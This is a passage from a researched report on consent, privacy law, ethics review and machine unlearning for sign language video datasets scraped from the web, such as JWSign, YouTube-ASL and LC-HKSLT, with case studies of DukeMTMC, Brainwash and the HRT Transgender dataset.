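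The fourth case rests on federal copyright law rather than privacy. YouTube users accuse Runway AI, which makes video generators, of violating the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by scraping their videos for training. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports that by early November a federal judge in New York had refused to dismiss the claim. The judge found only that the allegations were sufficient at this stage. If the recipe video were in Runway's training data, the friend who filmed it could, as the copyright holder, have a claim under this theory, but the woman who signs in it probably could not.

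### The signers of JWSign under both systems

The same JWSign recordings can fall under different rules depending on what software computes from them. For example, one team might convert the videos to pose estimates, delete the images and train a translation model. Another might do the same but also compute a face embedding for each clip and group the clips by signer, as Gueuwou and colleagues did to count the signers.

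| Question | Pose estimates only | Face embeddings as well |
|---|---|---|
| EU: personal data? | Yes, while the web addresses lead back to the videos | Yes |
| EU: sensitive because of religion? | Very probably | Very probably |
| EU: biometric data used to identify? | Probably not | Probably, though unsettled for a one-off count |
| Illinois: a scan of hand or face geometry? | Unsettled | Probably |
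| Illinois: written release needed? | Only if the points count as a scan and the act applies | Yes, if the act applies |

Which law applies to JWSign depends on who controlled the project. JWSign has four authors, who worked at institutions in Ghana, France, Switzerland and Ohio. If the French institution helped decide how to use the videos, the GDPR covers its part of the work, including the recordings of signers outside Europe. Ghana and Switzerland have their own data protection laws. The Illinois act probably doesn't apply, because nothing suggests the work took place in Illinois.

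In Europe, the GDPR would still apply if the team published links instead of videos. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that a search engine handles personal data when it lists links to pages about a person, and an index of signing clips works in much the same way. The team that uses only poses would need a legal ground, perhaps legitimate interest or a public task. Because the clips reveal religion, it would also need an exception, most plausibly research under national law. It would have to inform the signers or, if that took disproportionate effort, publish the information and protect them in other ways. None of this necessarily requires their consent. The team that computes embeddings probably handles a second kind of sensitive data, which it would also have to justify. To show that the embeddings were necessary, it would have to explain why it couldn't have asked the organisation how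 many translators it has.

In Illinois, a company that used only pose estimates would have a reasonable defence, though no settled rule covers them. Software such as MediaPipe measures points on the face and both hands, which sounds like "hand or face geometry", but the company could argue that it never computed anything that could identify a signer. The experiments that recognised signers from their skeletons weaken that argument.

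If the company computed embeddings in Chicago without written releases, it would face much greater legal risk. Damages for 1,460 signers would be $1.46 million at $1,000 each, or $7.3 million at $5,000 each. Until 2024, when the legislature limited each person to a single recovery, the state's supreme court had treated every scan as a separate violation. JWSign's hours and average clip length imply about 472,000 clips, so one scan per clip could have cost $472 million at the lower rate and about $2.4 billion at the higher one. Whether a signer recorded in Ghana could claim against a company in Chicago is also unsettled.

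## What institutional review covers

Before university researchers study people, a committee may have to approve the plan. In the United States this committee is an institutional review board (IRB), and most other countries have research ethics committees. A board can change or stop a project before anyone downloads a video, while lawsuits and deletion requests under privacy law usually come afterwards. For most web video, however, American rules let researchers go ahead without a board's approval.

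### How a board works

The main American regulation is the Common Rule, which sixteen federal departments and agencies share. It dates from 1991, and a major revision took full effect in January 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). It applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. Many universities voluntarily apply it to their other research.

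The Department of Health and Human Services sets out the rules for institutional review boards in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a project, require changes or reject it. Before approving a project, the board must find that the researchers have kept the risks low, that the expected benefits justify those risks, and that the researchers will seek informed consent and protect privacy where appropriate.

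A board can waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare, and the research isn't practicable without it. Minimal risk means no more risk than people ordinarily face in daily life or in a routine examination. The JWSign argument resembles the minimal-risk condition, but Gueuwou and colleagues judged the risk themselves. A board would also have had to consider whether asking the signers was practicable.

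### A downloaded video under the Common Rule

Suppose a university team with a federal grant downloads the recipe video to train a translation model. The project counts as research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". The woman in the video is a human subject only if she is alive and at least one of these is true:

1. The researchers obtain information about her by intervening in her life or interacting with her, which includes communicating with her.
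2. The researchers obtain, use, study, analyse or generate identifiable private information about her.

The team never contacts her, so the first condition isn't met. The second requires information that is both identifiable and private. It is identifiable if the researchers could readily work out who she is, and her face and her friend's channel may be enough for that. It is private if she could reasonably expect that nobody was watching or recording her, or if she provided it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it to stay out of public view, like a medical record. Because she was signing to a camera and her friend published the video, most boards would probably conclude that it isn't private, so she is not a human subject and the project needs no review.

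She might object that she expected her friend to show the video only to their families. The information could then count as private, but the research would still be exempt. The Common Rule exempts secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose, if the identifiable private information is "publicly available". The rule doesn't define that phrase, and the exemption doesn't depend on who made the information public or whether the person depicted knew. It also applies to research on children, so the team could use the video a relative posted of the child.

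If the team instead invited the woman to sign the same recipe in front of a webcam, she would be a human subject, because the researchers would be interacting with her. They could qualify for an exemption for brief, harmless activities, but only if she agreed in advance. They could also ask for broad consent, a single agreement that covers storing her video and using it in later research, but they would have to give her a general description of that research and of who might do it. A team that asks signers for recordings therefore has more to do than one that downloads them. Another exemption, for data recorded without identifying details, requires that the researchers not contact the people concerned.

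Face search might bring a project back under review, because the definition includes private information that researchers generate. A team that matched signers' faces to names, and so learned which private individuals were deaf, might be generating such information. It is unsettled whether a board would agree. The rule requires federal agencies to reconsider the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years and to list technologies that can produce identifiable information. The Congressional Research Service says some commentators question the current definition because AI makes it easier to re-identify people.

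Federal advisers agreed that most public data falls outside the rule. In *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*, approved in July 2022, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) concluded that only a subset of AI studies would need review (HHS, 2022). To need it, a study would have to use data that is identifiable and private but not publicly available.

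Researchers are not supposed to decide alone that their project falls outside the rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained in a letter (EFF, 2020) that government researchers at NIST never asked anyone else to make that decision about a dataset of tattoo pictures. Nearly 30 institutions requested and received the pictures.

### Britain and company laboratories

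In Britain, the law requires ethics review for some medical research, such as drug trials, but not for most research on recordings of signing. University committees review research on these recordings under their own policies and funders' conditions. Many committees ask applicants whether a project uses personal data, and under British data protection law a public video of an identifiable person is personal data. A British team might therefore have to declare the recipe video to its university when an American team would not. The video still might not receive close scrutiny, because policies differ between universities and some committees use a short checklist for public data.

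A company that trains on web video with its own money is normally outside the Common Rule, even if the video is private. If Google paid for YouTube-ASL itself, for example, the rule did not require a board to review it. A company can voluntarily set up a board for such research or hire a commercial one, but if it sets up its own, it also decides how much power the board has. Privacy law still applies, but under that law the company makes the first assessment of its own interests and risks.

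### Students filmed at Duke

In March 2014, Carlo Tomasi's computer vision group at Duke University used eight cameras to film people walking between classes. The group wanted software that could follow a person from one camera to the next. The resulting dataset, DukeMTMC, has more than two million frames of about 2,000 people, according to the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019). The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the work.

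Duke's review board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data only with researchers who requested it. The group filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. In a letter to the newspaper, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), Tomasi wrote that he had put up posters at every entrance, as directed, with contact details for anyone who wanted footage erased, and that nobody had asked. He apologised for not consulting the board when his plans changed and said he had never worked on face recognition.

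The board had already required the most useful safeguard, access on request, which would have told Duke who had the recordings and let it refuse some requests. But the board relied on the researchers to report changes before making them, as the Common Rule requires. It investigated only after press reports, and Duke took the website down on 25 April 2019, more than two years after the group published the dataset. By then Chinese researchers accounted for 143 verified citations, nearly half the world total, and users included two military academies. Researchers continued to use copies after the withdrawal. Harvey (2021) points out in *Duke MTMC Dataset* that the cameras also recorded students entering the university's chapel.

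A review board might have found the public download page during a yearly check, but the revised Common Rule no longer requires one for many low-risk studies or for studies with only data analysis left, unless the board decides otherwise.

### A café webcam in San Francisco

The Brainwash dataset came from a webcam that streamed live on the internet from San Francisco's BrainWash café. Harvey's *Brainwash Dataset* (2021) reports 11,917 images from three days in autumn 2014, with 81,973 heads marked. Researchers at Stanford used the images to train software to find people in crowded scenes.

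Stanford has not said whether its review board reviewed the project, and the board declined to comment to the Stanford Daily, the student newspaper. A university spokesperson told the Daily that the board doesn't require consent when researchers use existing public images in this way (*As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions*, 2020). Stanford also applies less privacy scrutiny when its researchers did not create the raw data. The café owners had installed the camera and a streaming company had broadcast the pictures, so Stanford did not treat its researchers as having collected them. The researchers' paper does not mention any notice to customers.

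A board could have asked whether the customers knew about the webcam. People in a café expect other customers to see them, and perhaps a security camera to record them, but many would not expect a worldwide broadcast. Even if the board had decided the recordings were private, the exemption would probably have applied because anyone could watch the stream. A board that reviewed the project anyway could have asked the researchers to share the data only on request, as Duke's did. It might also have reasonably judged the risk small, since most of the faces are too blurry to make out.

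Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology later used the images in two projects. Stanford removed the dataset by June 2019 at the request of the person who had deposited it. A Stanford spokesperson said the university does not track how people use research materials once they are public.

### Transgender people's YouTube videos

Karl Ricanek's laboratory at the University of North Carolina Wilmington built the HRT Transgender Dataset to help face recognition keep working after hormone therapy changes a person's face. The dataset contains over a million frames from YouTube videos in which 38 transgender people documented their transitions. In *Feeling fixes*, Keyes and Austin (2022) reconstructed the dataset's history through a public records request.

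Ricanek submitted no formal application for ethics approval, and the review board had no record of the project. But according to Vice's *Facial Recognition Researcher Left a Trans Database Exposed for Years*, the board told Keyes that it had not required an application because the images came from a public social media site. Ricanek says the board told him the same. The lack of review therefore can't be blamed on Ricanek alone, because it followed from how the board read the rules.

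The records contradict much of what he had told journalists and the people in the videos.

| Ricanek's account | What Keyes and Austin found |
|---|---|
| The videos had Creative Commons licences | None of the videos they could identify had one |
| The team had contacted the people in the videos | No record of this, and an email from a team member suggesting there was no written consent |
| Other researchers received only links | An online folder held the complete videos |
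| Distribution stopped in 2014 | Researchers received access as late as 2017, and the folder was still open in April 2021 |

The university had lost most of its emails from before 2014, so the missing record of contact doesn't prove that Ricanek never contacted the people in the dataset. He told Vice that he wrote to everyone he could find and that nobody refused. But Chase Ross, one of the people in the dataset, learned about it from Vice's reporter and said he was shocked.

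Fifteen institutions in seven countries made 16 requests for the data, and the laboratory approved all of them. In 2015 a colleague warned Ricanek that 13 of the videos had gone offline and that the team couldn't share the images without the owners' permission. He told her to send them anyway.

A review board could have asked how easily someone could identify the people in the videos. Years later, Keyes and Austin used the old links to reconstruct 29 videos and their contributors' profiles, and in 17 cases found names, email addresses or other social media accounts. They argue that the university's policy required a formal application for research on identifiable people, even when the data was public. A board could also have required the laboratory to delete a video when its owner took it down.

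The board would have found it harder to act on the broader objection that the technology could help police and border agencies track transgender people, because under the Common Rule, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The board could have considered the risk to the 38 people from releasing their videos, but probably not the risk to other transgender people from a better face recognition system.

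### Whether public data should stay exempt

The exemption spares a lot of harmless research from review. Without it, a linguist who counts how often television interpreters use a particular sign would have to wait for a board's approval, with little benefit to the interpreters. The exemption also protects research on public life. If universities needed the consent of everyone they studied, politicians could refuse to let researchers analyse their speeches. A cautious board might also block a study that embarrassed a powerful institution.

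People who investigate datasets also benefit from loose rules on using public data. Scheuerman and colleagues criticize how vision datasets treat people, but warn that outlawing web scraping altogether could hamper audits and give websites too much power. Keyes and Austin had to trace identifiable people from public links to study a dataset of transgender people. They asked their university's board about contacting the researchers who had reused the dataset, and the board decided that this wasn't formal research.

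Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) at Sony AI, the part of Sony that made FHIBE, argue in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* that research protocols written for medicine suit data-driven research badly. They say regulators treat public data as posing minimal risk, although combining harmless-looking pieces of information can reveal sensitive traits, and other people can use a dataset for purposes such as predicting sexual orientation or criminality. The American exemption is broader than this criticism implies, because it applies to public information without any finding about risk.

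Andrews and colleagues also doubt that people can protect themselves later. People can ask to have their pictures removed from FFHQ, a collection of web photographs used to train many face generators, but they first have to discover that they are in it.

Scheuerman and colleagues studied this problem in their 125 vision datasets. They borrowed the idea of traceability from food science, where it means being able to follow a product through its whole life using recorded identifiers. People usually can't trace pictures of themselves this way, because researchers copy the pictures into new datasets and may withdraw the old ones without telling anyone. The people pictured don't know about these uses and can't control them.

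Without traceability, a board can learn little about harm from the absence of complaints. At Duke, nobody asked Tomasi to erase footage, but some people may not have read the posters, and none could have known from them that military researchers abroad would use the recordings. The case for the exemption is weaker if the people affected can't discover a mistake and ask someone to correct it.

The arguments for the exemption mostly concern studying public material, while the three cases went wrong mainly when researchers released recordings to others. The Common Rule already has a procedure that could deal with release, called limited review, in which the board checks only whether researchers adequately protect privacy and confidentiality. Some researchers who record identifiable people in public already need this review. Requiring it before anyone releases a scraped dataset of identifiable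 people would not affect the linguist, and it would have given a board a reason to look at the café images and the transgender dataset. The requirement would not cover most company laboratories.

### Changes since 2025

American rules have not moved in this direction. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed two open questions for policymakers: whether the Common Rule should apply to secondary research that develops AI, and whether its protections are sufficient.

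The government has cut back the bodies that normally work on such questions. It terminated SACHRP, the committee that wrote the 2022 advice on AI, from 31 March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee*. The office that oversees review boards shrank that spring to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 when fully staffed, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. The office's director, Molly Klote, lost her job in July after six months. She had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to fund someone to study parts of the revised rule, as Defino (2025) reports in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*. New federal guidance on public data therefore seems unlikely to come soon.

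A proposal from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, deals more directly with the release of data. In December 2025 the agency asked for comments on a policy that would require controlled access for certain data about research participants, so other researchers would have to apply to use it (NIH, 2025). The data include facial imaging, according to *NIH Requests Public Input on New Human Data Protection Policies*, from COSSA, an association of social science organisations. Duke's board had set much the same condition for DukeMTMC. But the proposal concerns research participants, so it probably wouldn't cover signers whose videos a team had downloaded from YouTube.

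Some universities add their own rules. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County keeps a list of approved sources of public data without identifying details. On its page *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information*, the university tells researchers to contact the research office if merging public datasets could make it easier to identify someone. The federal exemption does not address this risk.

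Andrews and colleagues suggest reviewing datasets separately from the studies that use them. Dataset makers would write down a dataset's purpose before collecting anything, and other researchers could review that statement. They also suggest that a steering board or charitable trust, made up of people who appear in the dataset, decide who may use it. This could work for LC-HKSLT because it has few interpreters. The makers of YouTube-SL-25 would first have to find some of its signers and tell them they are in it.

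## What ethics statements claim

When no review board examines a dataset, the authors' ethics statement is often the only public explanation of why they didn't ask the people in it for consent. The JWSign argument comes from one of these statements. Many conferences now expect authors to write them, so readers can compare how different teams defend the same decision.

### What conferences ask

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks authors to complete a checklist, answering yes, no or not applicable to each question and explaining why. The questions cover licences, safeguards for risky data, payment of participants and approval by a review board. Since 2024 the organisers have rejected papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them. Under its code of ethics, the conference also asks anyone who builds a dataset from real people's data to get their explicit consent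 or explain why they couldn't. It tells authors not to use datasets that their makers have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish much of the research on sign language translation, has a similar checklist. It includes a question about whether and how authors obtained consent from the people whose data they use. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, relies more on guidelines that encourage authors to discuss personal data and consent.

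The paper's ordinary reviewers, most of whom volunteered to judge the technical work, read these answers first. A reviewer who sees a problem can flag the paper for ethics reviewers, who advise the conference chairs. The chairs can request changes, accept the paper on conditions or reject it, but rejection is rare. In 2020, the first year NeurIPS required a statement on broader impact, its organisers reported rejecting four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. Under the current instructions, an honest "no" on the checklist does not normally count against a paper.

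Datasets often come with a datasheet, which answers a standard set of questions that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. The questions cover why the makers built the dataset, how they collected it, whether the people in it consented and who maintains it.

Datasheets can be precise about technical matters. In the datasheet for a set of Wikipedia articles that ASL interpreters translated on request, Microsoft lists the 637 recordings it removed and the reasons, such as 110 webcam failures and one video that ran for more than 1,000 seconds.

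### "Not applicable"

YouTube-ASL, which Google researchers published at NeurIPS in 2023, has a datasheet that covers the depicted people in five questions.

| Question | Answer for YouTube-ASL |
|---|---|
| Did anyone conduct an ethical review? | No |
| Did the makers notify the people? | No, because they provide only video IDs |
| Did the people consent? | Not applicable |
| Can they revoke consent? | If a user removes a video, it is no longer available |
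| Did anyone analyse the impact on them? | No |

"Not applicable" makes sense only if the dataset is just a list of video IDs. But the same researchers downloaded the videos, computed pose estimates from them and trained translation models on the results. The datasheet question covers the use of people's data as well as its collection, so the accurate answer was no.

The datasheet also says that the list adds no information about people beyond what their videos already show. But the researchers' checks made it a list of videos in which somebody uses ASL, and many of these people are probably deaf. Anyone could infer that from one video, but the list lets a stranger find thousands of these people without having to search for them.

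In their paper, Uthus and colleagues discuss privacy, representation and the risk that people will rely on poor translations, but never mention consent. The datasheet included questions about review and notification, and without them readers would not know that nobody reviewed the project or notified the signers.

### Six defences

The statements defend using recordings without consent in six main ways. The table shows which defences the makers of four datasets offer.

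| Defence | JWSign | YouTube-ASL | YouTube-SL-25 | LC-HKSLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The videos were already public | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The dataset contains only links | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| The model outputs only text | Yes | | | |
| Masking or poses hide identity | | Poses | Poses | Blurring, promised |
| The use is non-commercial | Yes | | | Yes |
| Permission or removal | Asked the website's owner | | | Removal on request |

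None of the four teams reports asking a signer for consent. Only Gueuwou and colleagues rely on text output, which makes recovering a face harder but not impossible. The argument from public availability is stronger for a vlogger than for a child in a relative's video.

The two Google teams trained their own models on pose estimates, which both teams describe as "a form of anonymization". Pose estimates protect signers only partly, because acquaintances and software can sometimes recognise people from them. The protection also covers only Google's models, since anyone else can train on the full videos. Google released both lists of video IDs under a licence that allows commercial use, but the videos remain subject to their own licences and YouTube's terms.

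A promise of non-commercial use mostly addresses concerns about money. It might reassure an interpreter who fears that a company will replace her, but it does nothing for someone who doesn't want strangers to study her face. It is also hard to enforce once other people have the data.

Jiang and colleagues give the fullest list of safeguards in the LC-HKSLT paper, where they call privacy "a first-class concern". They promise to blur every face, leave out names, forbid biometric identification and remove clips at the request of anyone who appears in them. But they also plan to publish the YouTube video ID and time range of each clip, so anyone can open the original and see the interpreter's face. The blurring would still keep faces out of models trained on the released clips.

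The removal process would be difficult to use because an interpreter has to send the video ID and time range of whatever she wants removed. With 14 interpreters and 432,000 clips, the average interpreter appears in about 31,000 clips, or 94 hours of video. Jiang and colleagues could make this easier by letting her ask once for the removal of everything that shows her. They also promise to remove her clips only from "future releases".

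Some papers raise ethical problems without taking responsibility for solving them. *SignDATA* (Chen and Lin, 2026) presents a toolkit that prepares sign language videos for training. It acknowledges that collecting videos from YouTube raises questions about informed consent, and warns that poses are "not a guarantee of privacy preservation", but leaves users to comply with each dataset's licences and terms. The paper describes the toolkit's video output as "optionally cropped and obfuscated", but its conclusion lists obfuscation that would hide the signer as future work.

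In their survey of 120 sign language datasets, Ni and colleagues note that many videos show identifiable faces, and urge dataset makers to state licence terms and consider blurring or restricted access. Their ethics section doesn't mention consent. For more on signer privacy, it refers readers to the section on building future datasets. That section recommends YouTube as a source of varied topics and doesn't discuss licences, blurring or access.

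That section also calls for dataset makers to record each signer's age, gender, region, dialect and dominant hand. This would help researchers check whether a model works for everyone, but it would make signers easier to identify. In the earlier example of 5,500 Swiss German signers, gender, age band and region narrowed the search to about 80 people. If a tenth of them are left-handed, knowing that a signer is left-handed would leave about eight. Dataset makers could avoid much of this risk by publishing totals for the whole dataset instead of details for each signer.

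### What happens when a video disappears

The links-only defence is partly that the dataset maker hosts no videos, but it also covers deletion. Tanzer and Zhang say they publish only IDs "so that deletions are automatically reflected in the corpus". This is an advantage over publishing the files, because Google doesn't have to process a request when the friend deletes the recipe video.

But deleting a video doesn't affect copies that were already made, or any poses and features that a trainer has computed from it. The SignDATA toolkit, for example, downloads YouTube-ASL videos, cuts them into clips, and packs them with their captions into archive files for training.

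Other people may also republish the files. Google's Kinetics, a large collection of clips for action recognition, began as a list of YouTube links. As videos disappeared, a non-profit foundation put copies online so that researchers could keep using the same data. Researchers can't compare two models fairly if each trained on a different remainder of the list, and Ni and colleagues accordingly list dead links among YouTube-ASL's drawbacks. But dead links also protect the signers, so there is constant pressure to work around that protection.

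Deletion is also a poor substitute for withdrawing consent, since only the account holder can delete a video. The woman in the recipe video would have to persuade her friend, and neither of them is likely to know that the list exists. A vlogger who wants deaf viewers to keep watching her videos but doesn't want companies to train on them would have to take them down for everyone. She could ask Google to remove her video IDs instead, but she would need them removed from both YouTube-ASL and YouTube-SL-25, which includes all the YouTube-ASL videos.

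Model trainers could strengthen the defence by checking every video ID before a training run and discarding clips whose originals are no longer available. SignDATA stores the ID with each clip, so a short program could do this. Some uploaders delete videos for reasons unrelated to AI, so the check would also remove some usable data. Neither Google ethics statement includes a request for trainers to do it.

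Another option is to restrict access to the files, as BOBSL does. BOBSL's users sign a form, so its makers know who has copies and can contact them, while Google can't know everyone who has used its public lists. Ni and colleagues regard such agreements as a barrier to open research, and they are, particularly for researchers without an institution.

### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

The best evidence on what happens after a dataset is withdrawn comes from a 2021 study by Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton University. They examined 951 papers connected with three collections of people's images: DukeMTMC, the campus recordings from Duke; MS-Celeb-1M, millions of web photographs gathered by Microsoft; and Labeled Faces in the Wild.

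Duke and Microsoft withdrew their datasets in 2019. The Princeton researchers found that people kept using the data, including in hundreds of papers published months after the withdrawals. Copies remained on file-sharing sites. Other researchers had built new datasets from the old ones by cropping the pictures or by cleaning or adding labels, and these stayed available under their own names. A researcher who downloaded a derived dataset might never have seen a notice that the original had been withdrawn.

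Microsoft restricted its MS-Celeb-1M image dataset to non-commercial research, but developers trained face recognition models on it and posted them under licences that allowed commercial use. It is legally unclear whether a restriction on using pictures also applies to a model trained on them.

Labeled Faces in the Wild was never withdrawn. Its makers eventually added a warning that a good score on it doesn't show that a system is ready for commercial use, after it had been a standard test for over a decade.

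The datasets in the Princeton study were published as files, so the findings don't transfer exactly to lists of links. Links are worse in one respect, because nobody announces when a single YouTube video disappears, and a rule against withdrawn datasets doesn't apply while the dataset as a whole is still available. When Duke took down its website, some researchers heard about it, and a conference could tell authors to stop using the dataset.

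### Removing one person from a trained model

Deleting the copies still leaves the models trained on them. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. The aim is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on those examples. Researchers often define this with a formula much like the one for differential privacy:

P[U(M(d), x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(d without x) ∈ S] + δ

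M(d) is the model trained on dataset d, x is the data to remove, U is the unlearning procedure, and S is any set of possible resulting models. The same inequality must hold with the two probabilities swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ make it harder to tell the unlearned model from one trained without x.

Retraining from scratch without x satisfies the definition perfectly. Sign language translation models are small enough to make this affordable, though it is often dismissed as too expensive. Uthus and colleagues report that 1,000 training steps took about a quarter of an hour on one of Google's TPU v4 chips. Their best model took 205,000 steps, or about 51 chip-hours, which would probably cost a few hundred dollars at most to rent. Google could afford to retrain that model every month without the deleted videos. For models of this size, finding out whose recordings to remove is harder than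 retraining.

Retraining a large general-purpose video model for each removal request would cost far too much. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model trained on the part that contains it. With 20 parts, removing one clip takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining on all the data.

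This saving depends on how the developer divides the data. If a signer's 300 clips are scattered at random over 20 parts, every part almost certainly contains some, and the developer has to retrain everything. Keeping each signer's clips together avoids this, but the models still learn from less data. On a fixed Hong Kong test, Jiang and colleagues' BLEU score rose from 21.15 with a 30-hour set to 30.22 with the full collection of about 1,300 hours. Combining the models' answers would recover some of the lost quality, but probably not all of it.

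Faster methods adjust the finished model instead. One approach trains it briefly to do worse on the unwanted examples, then trains it again on the remaining ones to restore its performance. In 2023 a NeurIPS competition tested such methods on a model that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. Nearly 1,200 teams took part, and the best entries beat earlier methods. But these methods only approximate a retrained model, and they can fail in unexpected ways.

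In a 2024 study of language models, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models kept about 21 percent of the knowledge that several unlearning methods were supposed to remove. When the researchers stored the same models' parameters with less precision, a routine step to save memory, the figure rose to 83 percent, which means the methods had hidden the information more than they had removed it. The tests covered only text, and newer methods may do better, but a developer who uses a fast method should test for this before telling someone that their data is gone.

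The person who asked has no good way to check, because membership inference can't prove whether a model was trained on a recording. She would have to trust the developer's records or an auditor's inspection of them.

Regulators have sometimes chosen the simpler remedy of deleting the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Deletion avoids the technical problem, but a developer is unlikely to delete a model voluntarily just because one interpreter objects.

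### What became of JWSign

Gueuwou and colleagues wrote that they would abide by the decision if the Jehovah's Witnesses refused permission. Since their paper appeared in the findings of an ACL conference in December 2023, there has been no public sign of a reply, a refusal or the removal of the loader. Researchers still cite the dataset, including Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues in their October 2026 review. Tanzer and Zhang list it as the largest earlier collection for more than 30 sign languages and suggest that Bible translations could help balance the data across languages.

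The organisation might well have refused. A few years earlier, it reportedly turned down researchers working on African languages who asked to use the written texts on the same website. The site's terms forbid distributing tools made to scrape its text or pictures, but allow free, non-commercial programs that download files such as videos. The JWSign loader downloads videos, which seems to be allowed, but it also collects the text of each verse, which may not be.

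The researchers treated the organisation's silence as permission to continue. That is more defensible here than with Twitch's training setting, because they wrote to the organisation directly and told readers what they had done. But the people on camera did not receive the letter. If the organisation refused now, the researchers could take down the index, but they couldn't recall copies that others had made of the index or the videos.

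Gueuwou and colleagues also write in the statement that "we neither upload nor copy the actual data". This is true of what they distribute but inaccurate overall, because they resized the videos, extracted features from them and ran face recognition on each clip, which required downloading the videos at least temporarily.

### How often papers mention consent

Few researchers have counted how often papers mention consent or ethics review. In 2021 Sebastin Santy and colleagues searched computational linguistics papers for mentions of formal ethics review and found that such mentions were rare but becoming more common. Raji and Fried's survey tracked consent, but only for face datasets.

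Ni and colleagues' survey of sign language datasets would have been a natural place to count how many report consent, but its main tables leave it out and give languages, hours, signers and topics. They also tried to record how diverse the signers were and how well annotators agreed, but found that dataset makers rarely report either.

Of the six ethics sections compared here, covering four datasets, a toolkit and a survey, only those for JWSign and SignDATA mention consent. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate. Researchers who did ask signers are more direct about consent. In describing ASL Citizen, Microsoft lists "lack of consent for video use" among the faults of earlier datasets.

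### Disclosure and asking

The best argument for ethics statements is that they put claims on record where others can check them. Without the JWSign statement, readers would not know that the researchers had contacted the website's owner but not the signers, or why they thought this was acceptable. Outsiders can also check whether promises are kept, such as whether the published LC-HKSLT clips have blurred faces and whether the dataset's makers answer removal requests.

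Writing a statement may also change what researchers do. An author who has to explain how people can withdraw might set up a way for them to do so. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because the projects that changed most may leave no record of their original plans.

The main argument against the statements is that authors write them too late. By the time Google's researchers filled in the YouTube-ASL datasheet, they had already chosen the videos and trained the models. Answering "no" to the question about ethical review could inform readers but couldn't lead to a review. A board that sees a plan before collection can still require researchers to ask the people recorded for consent, although American boards rarely see plans that use only public video.

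An ethics statement can also make a decision look more settled than it is. A reviewer who sees a completed datasheet may assume that somebody has dealt with consent, even when the answer to the consent question is "not applicable". The next team can then cite the earlier paper as a precedent. Tanzer and Zhang, for example, begin their ethics statement by saying that the considerations are very similar to those for YouTube-ASL, and they repeat the main defences given for that dataset.

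Penalising authors who didn't ask for consent might backfire. Gueuwou and colleagues admitted that they had not contacted the signers, while other teams didn't mention the subject. If reviewers penalised only those who admitted it, authors would learn to say less. It would be fairer for conferences to require every team that builds a dataset of identifiable people to say whether they asked, whom they asked and what happened, and to reject "not applicable" as an answer. Conferences already reject papers with no checklist, so enforcing this would take little extra work.
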